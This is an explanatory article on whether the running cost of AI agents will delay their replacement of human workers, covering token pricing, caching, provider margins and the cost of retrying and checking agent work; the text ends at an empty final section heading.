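# Whether the running cost of AI will delay its replacement of human labor

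## The argument that AI labor may work before it is affordable

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do some of the work that employers otherwise pay people to do. Unlike an ordinary computer program, which costs almost nothing to run after purchase, a language model occupies expensive chips for as long as it works, and the user pays for that time. A short answer costs very little, but a long task, in which the software may call the model hundreds of times, can cost enough that an employer has to compare it with a wage.

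Whether the running cost of AI will delay its replacement of human labor is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the question in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), when, by his account, almost no one was asking it. People who forecast automation often extend the measured trend in what the best systems can do. This gives a date when AI could do the work, but few employers would want to buy it then if it cost more to run than the people it would replace. Only capability would affect the timing if the systems were cheap from the start.

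### Training, inference and agents

A developer trains a language model by running large amounts of text and practice problems through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the output is good. The developer pays for training once, but running the finished model to do work, called inference, costs money at every use. Use is measured and priced in tokens, small pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that the model reads or writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the cost of inference as roughly the number of calls to the model times the number of tokens per call. Multiplying that by the price of a token gives the bill.

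Developers can often get the same improvement by spending more on either training or inference. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an example from board games, where a program gained as much from 15 times the computation during play as from 10 times the computation in training. For a single run, someone who has spent £1 million on training and £1 on inference would therefore do better to pay £15 for a longer run than £10 million for a better model. But the extra training costs £9 million once, while the extra inference costs £14 every time, so training becomes the cheaper option after about 640,000 runs. Replacing a workforce means a very large number of runs, so the cost of each run matters a great deal for labor.

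Most of the work at issue requires an agent, which is a model running in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as to open a file or test a program, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes the next instruction. This continues until the task is done or the run reaches a limit. Each turn of the loop adds the cost of another call to the model.

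Inference scaling means getting better results from a model by spending more computation on each task. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make several attempts from which the user keeps the best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. AISI gave the models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read, wrote and reasoned, which was ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, kept rising well past the point where other evaluators normally stop.

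The extra spending does not help on every task. In a companion piece, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that every model's performance on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, leveled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, more computation helps when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly cautions that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and verifies an answer.

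### The premises

The argument that cost will hold back automation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system able to do long or difficult work needs a lot of computation for each task.
2. The user pays for that computation at every use.
3. Employers replace people with AI only where doing so saves money.

Conclusion: AI will broadly replace human labor later than the date at which it becomes able to do so.

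The best evidence that capable systems need a lot of computation comes from AISI. For 289 tasks in software engineering and computer hacking, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough magnitudes of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The fitted curve is more reliable than these magnitudes, which are too loose to calculate with. A thousandfold increase in tokens from a minute to an hour, for example, would need a power of about 1.7. On either estimate, long tasks take many tokens. No model finished one simulated network attack, which would take an expert around 20 hours, with a limit below 30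 million tokens.

Few people dispute that users pay each time they use AI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) criticizes much of the rest of the argument but accepts that a developer can't spread the cost of inference over more customers, as it can with the cost of training. It is still unclear how large the payment for each use will be a year or two later.

The premise about employers is a simplification, but a reasonable starting point for most jobs. A firm might pay more for AI than for a worker if the AI delivers the work overnight, or if the firm cannot find anyone to do it. It might also keep its staff long after AI has become cheaper.

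The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. "A lot of computation" is an absolute amount, and wages also grow with the length of a task. A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. If an agent's bill grows in the same proportion, long tasks cost more in dollars but the agent stays just as competitive. Competitiveness depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of an AI run on a task divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. The argument therefore needs a further premise, usually left unstated, that this ratio is above 1 when AI first becomes able to do a kind of work. Most of the dispute is about this premise. AISI's curve does not establish it, because a power at or below 1 means that, for the cheapest successful runs, tokens per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer.

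### Capability, parity and adoption

Suppose a bookkeeper does the monthly accounts of a small restaurant. The job takes a day, most of it spent matching receipts to the bank statement and chasing missing invoices, and it costs the owner $300. (The figures are invented.)

The capability date is the day an agent first does these accounts as well as the bookkeeper does. The agent reads every document several times and checks its own totals, and a run costs $3,000. The owner may read about it in the news but has no reason to buy it at that price.

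Later, the same work at the same quality costs $300. This is cost parity, and the time since the capability date is the parity lag. The lag would be one year if the price fell tenfold a year, which is the upper end of Epoch AI's very rough estimates for a fixed level of performance. If an agent cost $20 on the first day it could do the accounts, there would be no lag, and running cost would cause no delay.

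The adoption date, when most restaurants have switched, comes later than parity. Owners have to hear of the product and trust it with their bank records, and some will wait until a contract ends or a bookkeeper retires. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence about running cost, since an agent at a tenth of the bookkeeper's price would still take years to spread.

Forecasters usually estimate the capability date from time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a research group in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance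 of success to the human time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could take over every job done in eight-hour days. The people it times are new to the project, so they are more like new contractors than established employees. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, extends METR's trend to estimate when horizons would reach a working day, week, month and year, but warns that these dates are not forecasts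 of when products get replaced. In the bookkeeping example, the projected dates are relevant only to the first of the three dates.

Even the date at which AI can do a job depends on a budget, because the measured horizon depends on how much the tester is willing to spend. AISI measured the length of hacking task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened that horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. A tester with a larger budget will therefore report a capability earlier, with the same model. These figures don't show that seven times the work costs twenty times as much, because many runs never reach the token limit.

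The newest systems are difficult to assess because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its set of tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How running cost became a question about dates

Running cost was a minor concern for earlier kinds of AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which models when firms gain by automating tasks with computer vision, treats inference as a small expense compared with the other costs. To avoid understating that expense, it assumes that the machine must match a worker who makes one classification every second, far more than a real job would involve. Early chatbots also cost little to run per task, because their tasks were so short. According to the newsletter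 Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could manage programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could manage tasks of about 4 minutes.

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the user pays for the working as well as the answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with both more training and more computation per problem. According to Ord's reading of OpenAI's chart, relayed by Epoch AI, 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. A buyer could now get a markedly better result from the same model by paying more for each question, with no obvious point at which to stop.

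OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, showed what the top of that range might cost. In the same month it was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and earlier models had found very hard. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that o3 scored 82.8% at a price of $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. A second setting used about 172 times the computation and scored 91.5%. OpenAI did not disclose what that cost, but if cost rose in proportion to computation, it was about $2,900 a puzzle. Even this may be low, because some months later Data Phoenix, in *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, reported an estimate of around $200 a puzzle for the cheaper setting, based on the price of another OpenAI model. On that basis, the more expensive setting would have cost more than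 $34,000 a puzzle.

The test's organizers had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. On these figures, the cheaper setting had a cost ratio between 3 and 40, and the more expensive one had a ratio in the hundreds or thousands. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, called the result a genuine breakthrough but also wrote that it "wouldn't quite be economical yet". The system had reached capability, or come near it, but was still some way from cost parity. It was unclear whether valuable work would follow the same pattern as puzzles, and for how long.

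There are three views on how much cost will delay AI's replacement of human labor. Ord thinks the delay will grow. He finds moderate evidence that the newest agents cost more per hour of human work replaced than earlier ones, which would leave practical use further behind the capabilities METR measures. Writers at Epoch AI expect a short delay because the price of a given capability falls so fast that a job costing $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data supports the view that cost adds no delay once AI is capable of the work. It found that frontier agents complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend.

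## What makes up the cost of one agent run

The first cost of an agent run is computing time on chips. The provider, the company that runs the model, buys or rents the chips and charges for their use by the token. Providers typically charge about five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, because writing uses the hardware much less efficiently.

### Reading and writing

When a request arrives, the model first processes all of the input at once, a stage called prefill. This produces the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), which stores intermediate results for each token so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and the whole KV cache from memory. Prefill keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, but during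 decode they spend much of their time waiting for data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a rack of 72 connected Nvidia GB200 chips. The calculation assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of its two jobs:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

The arithmetic for one token is:

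operations = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (k + v) × context length × heads × layers

The first term counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the token passes through. In Kimi K2.6, that is about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters. The second term is for attention, the step that relates a token to the text before it. The model repeats this step in every attention "head" of every layer. The lengths of the key and value vectors are k and v. Only the second term grows with the length of the context.

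As for moving data, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill needs one pass for the whole input, but decode needs one for every token it writes. Suppose that B users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Epoch's totals for serving them together are:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

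moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Providers can overlap the two jobs by using arithmetic units that sit idle during decode to start the next users' prefill, so the batch takes the larger of the two totals. Fetching the parameters a thousand times takes up almost all of the 869 milliseconds, and it takes as long for one user as for hundreds, so sharing a rack saves a lot of money. The formulas give about 109,000 output tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870, which makes each token cost roughly a sixth as much. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

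Long contexts reduce this saving. With 25,000 input tokens, the rack reaches the limit of its computing capacity at 130 users. Epoch's final estimates imply that the same chips complete about one-fortieth as many requests when the input is 128,000 tokens as when it is 8,000, although the input is only 16 times as long.

Providers also commonly use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Epoch estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Real racks are slower than the formulas suggest. After fitting the calculation to 111 measured runs, Epoch estimated that the chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, which brings the estimate for one rack to about 400,000 output tokens a second.

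### How the loop multiplies tokens

A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the software that runs an agent sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose each step adds *a* tokens to that history, some written by the model and some returned by a tool. The first call reads *a* tokens, the second reads 2*a*, and so on. Over *n* steps the input comes to:

a + 2a + … + na = a·n(n+1)/2

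An agent that rereads its whole history at every step processes 7,575,000 tokens over 100 steps of 1,500 tokens each, even though the history is only 150,000 tokens long at the end. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total, to about 30 million tokens.

Caching removes most of the repeated work. If the provider keeps the KV cache from the last call, the next call only has to process the new tokens. In the example, the new tokens total 150,000 over the whole run, or 2% of the input.

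Re-reading still costs the provider something. By Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so a history of 150,000 tokens would take around 5 gigabytes, which the provider has to store while the agent waits for a tool. Decode also has to read all of it for every new token. But Epoch treats each request as a single turn with nothing cached, so its figures for long inputs probably overstate what an agent's calls cost. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose measurements Epoch used, has since argued that tests with fixed-length inputs misrepresent real traffic, most of which now comes from agents that reuse much of their input.

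### The same run at list prices

If the model writes 500 of the 1,500 tokens in each step and tools return the rest, the model's output for the run is 50,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model of that name, released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input re-read from the cache costs $0.20 per million. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input and output prices, but at $0.40 per million for cached input. Both companies charge extra to store new text for reuse. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists storage at 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice that price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times its input price, or $10 per million tokens, for 30 minutes.

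Moonshot AI's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The company's own service, Kimi, charges $3 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 150,000 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.45 |
| Input re-read from cache | 7,425,000 | $1.49 | $2.97 | $2.23 |
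| Output | 50,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.75 |
| Total with caching | | $4.99 | $6.47 | $3.43 |
| Total without caching | | $62.60 | $62.60 | $23.48 |

Caching cuts the Fable 5.2 bill by a factor of more than 12. The open-weight Kimi K3 is 63% cheaper than Fable 5.2 without caching but only 31% cheaper with it, because Moonshot charges more than Anthropic for cached input.

Anthropic used to charge a tenth of the input price for cached text. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that it cut this charge by 75% in September, when it released Fable 5.1. At the old ratio, re-reading would cost $5.94 in the example and the whole run $9.44. For long runs on Anthropic's best models, cost estimates from before the cut can therefore be too high by a factor of two, even if the agent does exactly the same work.

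The result depends heavily on how much the model writes. If it reasoned for another 2,000 tokens before each step, and the software then dropped that reasoning from the history, the run on Fable 5.2 would cost $8 more, and reasoning would be the largest part of the cost.

Caching also reduces the effect of a run's length on its cost, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps. A 200-step run on Fable 5.2 would cost about $13, which is 2.6 times as much as a 100-step run, while a person who worked twice as long would cost twice as much.

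Hosting and web searches cost little by comparison. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host a running agent and $0.01 for each web search. Faster service can cost much more. Fable 5.2's fast mode doubles the token prices for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's fastest service for Astra costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. OpenAI also takes 40% off eligible background requests if the customer accepts an eight-hour window. Epoch's formulas suggest that speed is expensive because a provider has to put fewer users on a rack to answer each one faster, so each user pays for more of the parameter-fetching.

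### What agents use in practice

The invented run is close to what researchers have measured. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in June 2026. The sample covers 3.2 million users and 761 million calls to a model. The median call had 68,000 tokens of input, of which 63,000 came from the cache, and 247 tokens of output, not counting reasoning. Earlier studies of text chat found medians of 750 input tokens and 105 output tokens. An agent's call therefore has about 90 times as much input as a chat request, but only a little more than twice as much output.

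Agents also make many more calls. The median session had 15 and the average about 41, because a few sessions ran for a very long time. The agent started 87% of the calls itself, without waiting for the user. Between one message from the user and the next, the agent read 582,500 tokens on average and wrote 4,000. At Fable 5.2's prices that would cost about 64 cents, or $4.82 without caching. (The users' actual calls went to more than 27 different models.)

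*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which eight models attempted 500 real software problems four times each, with the full history sent again at every step. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. The difference in cost is smaller, because most of the extra tokens are cached input, which is billed at a steep discount. Even so, cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work in the paper's cost breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

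The same study found that the number of steps is hard to know in advance. On average, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Experts' estimates of how long a person would need did not predict token use well. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models could not predict their own token use either, and their predictions were consistently too low. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run, because some models use more tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each needed over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

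The size of the caching discount also depends on how people use the agent. In the Copilot data, about 90% of the input came from the cache while the agent was working by itself. The share fell to 55% at the first call after a new message from the user, and to 8% if the user had also changed models, since one model cannot use another's cache. Pauses caused most of the loss. The cache was nearly always intact after a pause of less than two minutes, but usually gone after more than ten. If a developer left the example run for half an hour near its end, and the cache was stored for only five minutes, the next call would have to process 150,000 tokens again, at $1.50 instead of 3 cents. An agent that replaces a worker should get a larger discount than Copilot's users do, because it seldom waits for a person.

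When the history of a long run approaches the model's input limit, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Liu and colleagues found compaction in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 73% of the input. Compaction requires an extra call to write the summary and makes most of the cache useless, but it stops the history from growing without limit. Over a very long run, total input therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. This may partly explain why the AI Security Institute found that token use rose no faster than human working time in the cheapest successful runs.

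### What the provider pays

The list price a customer pays can be well above or below what the run costs the provider. If a GB200 chip rents for $3 an hour (a round figure for illustration), a 72-chip rack costs $216 an hour. At Epoch's figure of 400,000 tokens a second, the rack generates 1.44 billion output tokens an hour. A million output tokens therefore cost 15 cents, including the cost of processing the 8 million input tokens that go with them.

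Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, more than 25 times the calculated cost, and bills input separately. Epoch nevertheless guesses that Moonshot sells the model close to cost. That guess fits the calculation only if real racks do far less work than the calculation allows. They probably do somewhat less. Copilot's traffic at its daytime peak was four to five times the overnight level, so chips bought for the peak are idle for much of the night. The test runs behind Epoch's estimate were also much smaller than a full rack. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap, and Epoch's guess about Moonshot's margin may be wrong.

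Company accounts are a better guide to margins, though they combine all of a company's products. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated what OpenAI earned and spent from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference computation cost about $4 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. Salaries, marketing and administration took most of the remainder, so OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research and Microsoft's share of revenue. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release and made a gross profit of $2 billion in the four months after, so it did not recover the cost of developing the model.

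The most useful number in that analysis for understanding the price of an agent run is the share of OpenAI's inference spending that went to free users, which was 40% to 50%. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computation for paying users and had revenue of about $13.1 billion, so it charged paying customers as a group nearly three times what their computation cost. It could still have lost money on particular customers, such as subscribers who run agents all day for a flat monthly fee.

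Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* puts Anthropic's 2024 gross margin at −94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on computation for every dollar of revenue. By December 2025, Anthropic was projecting a margin of about 40%, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Tunguz also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says computation costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue is up to $50 million per megawatt. Patel's revenue figure is the highest level reached, so it is closer to a ceiling than an average.

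Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that investors are subsidizing today's prices and will want their money back, as they did with ride-hailing. In a discussion of the forum post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, one participant pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was charging $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model only because of a temporary 75% discount from the normal price of $3.48.

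But most of the subsidy that Sevilla and colleagues found goes to free users and research, and an employer who pays list price per token gets little of it. At a 40% margin, the $5 run on Fable 5.2 would cost Anthropic about $3 in computation. Even if Anthropic were still losing money at its 2024 rate, it would have to charge just under $10 to cover the computation, less than a sixth of what the same run costs at today's list price without caching.

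## What a finished, checked piece of work costs

A $5 run is cheap only if the buyer can use the result. Some runs fail, and someone has to find out which ones. The cost per accepted result is the total cost of getting one usable piece of work, including failed attempts and checking.

Suppose a run costs *c*, checking its result costs *v*, and every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The buyer always pays for a first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − p, for a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The average number of attempts is therefore:

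1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Each attempt costs c + v, which gives:

cost per accepted result = (c + v)/p

Suppose an agent does the restaurant accounts that a bookkeeper does for $300. Each run costs $20, an accountant charges $60 to check it, and half of the runs are right. (These figures are invented too.) A run costs a fifteenth of the bookkeeper's fee, but a correct, checked set of accounts takes two runs and two checks on average, so it costs $160, more than half the fee. Halving the price of the run would bring that down to $140. Either halving the price of the check or raising the success rate to 80% would bring it down to $100.

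In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use the same formula without the checking cost. Their cost-of-pass is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the answer is correct, and it is infinite if the model never succeeds. They estimated what a human expert would charge for each problem, and assumed that the expert always gets it right. They sent each problem to whichever was cheaper, the model or the expert. On the AIME mathematics competition, this cost $15.33 a problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and very cheap model, and $2.03 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The reasoning model cost more per token, but far fewer problems went to the expert.

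Leaving out the cost of checking can make a useless system look cheap. Erol and colleagues showed this by having Llama-3.1-8B guess at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best of the serious entries. But about three quarters of the guesses are wrong, and it takes an expert to identify the correct ones. They note that a user can add the cost of checking to the formula, although their main results leave it out.

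### What review does to the savings

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of checking AI models' office work, using tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On a set of 220 tasks, the professional took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. A run of GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, but reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86.

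The paper compares three ways of using a model. The first is to accept its output unchecked. In the second, an expert reviews one attempt and does the whole job by hand if the attempt isn't good enough. This costs c + v + (1 − p)h on average, where *h* is the cost of the human work. In the third, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which costs (c + v)/p. The table shows the cost of an expert working alone divided by the cost of each method, so a figure below 1 means the method costs more than the expert alone.

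| Model | Win rate against the expert | No review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the expert before counting review, but with review it saves only 15% with one try, or 39% with repeated tries. The price of running GPT-5 hardly affects either saving. The cost per accepted result would fall by less than 1% if GPT-5 were free and rise by about 8% if it were ten times as expensive. Even a model that won every comparison would be only about four times cheaper than the expert if someone spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work.

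Both methods that include review break even at the same success rate, p = (c + v)/h, which is 24% on these averages. GPT-4o succeeded less often than that and lost money, although its runs cost only a few cents.

The savings on ordinary work are probably larger than these estimates. The review times come from graders who were ranking two or more pieces of work, which is likely to take longer than a routine check. Employers also review their staff's work. If the human work needed the same $86 review, GPT-5 with repeated tries would cost about half as much. The standard of success was also strict, because the model had to beat an experienced professional. When other experts re-examined the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its work in them as bad or catastrophic. They rated most of the rest as acceptable but weaker than the human version, and sometimes preferred GPT-5's.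 An employer who took anything usable would accept about 82% of GPT-5's work and pay less than a third of the expert's price for it.

However, the instructions in GDPval gave the model all the context it needed. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 had to work out the missing context itself, as employees often do, and it performed worse.

### How far retrying can go

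GDPval's success rates are averages, and models won less often on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple rule for the decline. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. For a task of length *T* and an agent with a 50% time horizon of *H*, the chance of success is then:

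p = 2^(−T/H)

The agent succeeds on half of the tasks whose length equals its 50% horizon, a quarter of those twice as long, and about 6% of those four times as long. This pattern would result if a long task were a chain of short ones and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. Under this rule, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

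The rule also gives the longest task on which retrying is cheaper than hiring a person. Let *r* be the cost ratio of a single run. With free checking, a success costs r × 2^(T/H) times what a person would cost, which reaches 1 when:

T/H = log₂(1/r)

At a cost ratio of 3%, the figure from the reanalysis of METR's data, the limit is about five horizons. A task of that length takes 33 attempts per success. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the limit would be a ten-hour task. A tenfold fall in price would extend it to about 17 hours, but doubling the agent's horizon would extend it to 20. (This assumes that a run still costs 3% of the human price on tasks well beyond the horizon.)

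Thirty-three attempts also produce 33 results to check. Checking costs almost nothing if a computer can do it, as with a formal proof or a program that has a complete set of tests. If a person has to check the results, and each check costs a share *s* of the human price, the limit becomes log₂(1/(r + s)). In GDPval, review cost 24% of the human price. At that rate, the limit falls from five horizons to 1.9, and a success on a task exactly as long as the agent's horizon costs 54% of the human price instead of 6%. Cheaper tokens would help little, because even free runs would raise the limit only to 2.1 horizons.

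### Other failure curves

The half-life rule is too optimistic about short tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the rule predicts a factor of about three. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which analyzes 10,664 runs, offers more support for the rule. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant proportion for each added unit of task length. In the other eight, it stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. But the study compared the proportional decline only with a straight line and a sudden drop, so it can't rule out a gentler curve.

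Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data in which the risk of failure per minute falls during a task. The reanalysis uses a Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(T/H)^k), which matches the half-life rule when *k* is 1. He puts *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With a lower *k*, the success rate falls more slowly beyond the horizon, but short tasks fail more often.

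*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which a task's length works like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of H succeeds at a task of length T with probability H/(H + T). Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, a ratio at one end of METR's range.

The next table gives the longest task on which retrying saves money under each curve if a run costs 3% of the human price. Task lengths are in multiples of the agent's horizon.

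| Cost of each check, as a share of the human price | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.1 | 14.9 | 32.3 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 24% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If checking is free, the limit varies by a factor of six depending on the curve. At GDPval's checking cost, all three limits are between 1.9 and 2.9 horizons. When checks are expensive, only a few attempts are affordable, so retrying is worthwhile only on tasks where the agent has a fair chance of success. On all three curves, that chance is 50% when the task is as long as the horizon.

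An employer could avoid the cost of checking only on tasks where the agent almost never fails. The curves differ most on how short those tasks would have to be. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the half-life rule predicts 99% reliability on tasks of up to 14 minutes, while the Weibull curve predicts it only on tasks of up to 50 seconds. Ord considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

### When another attempt fails the same way

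All of these limits assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which METR's data contradict. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If success depended only on the system, the length of the task, and luck, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. A failure that looks like bad luck therefore often means that this particular agent can't do the task.

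In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Its success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts two attempts per success. But a buyer who allowed up to three attempts at each of 100 tasks would pay for 200 attempts and get 50 successes, all on the first try. That is four attempts per success. Trying each task once and giving the failures to a person would be better. GPT-5's 15% saving with one try is therefore a safer estimate than its 39% saving with repeated tries. Patwardhan and colleagues expect later attempts to succeed more often than earlier ones, because a professional who sees what went wrong can write better instructions, but they did not measure that improvement or include it in their calculation.

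The gentler curves are also less reassuring because some tasks are riskier than others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If each task had a constant risk but the risk varied between tasks, the combined curve would look just as gentle, because most successes on long tasks would come from the less risky ones. Retrying a hard task would then be as unlikely to work as the half-life rule implies, and the limits of 15 and 32 horizons would be far too high.

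### Checking along the way

If someone checks a job in stages, the buyer doesn't have to repeat all of it after a failure. Under the half-life rule, a task four horizons long takes 16 attempts on average. If each run costs 3% of the human price and each check costs 24%, a success costs more than four times what a person would charge. If the buyer instead divides the task into four equal parts and checks each before starting the next, each part takes two attempts on average and the whole job costs 54% of the human price. A job of ten such parts would also cost 54% of its human price, so length would no longer limit which jobs AI can do for less than a person.

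Zhao tested something similar on chains of arithmetic, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When a chain ended at step 24, the model made an error in the last six steps 1.8% of the time, provided it had got the earlier ones right. When the same chain continued to step 48, it made an error in those six steps 13.4% of the time. Giving it the second half as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, brought the error rate back to about that of a short chain.

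The experiment supplied the correct intermediate value, which an employer would have to get some other way. In bookkeeping this can be easy, because the matched payments have to add up to the closing balance on the bank statement. But a wrong assumption in the first week of a research project may not show until the end. Dividing the work also helps less if long tasks are difficult for reasons other than their length, as they are on the rating view, because one part may contain all of the difficulty.

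### Mistakes that get through

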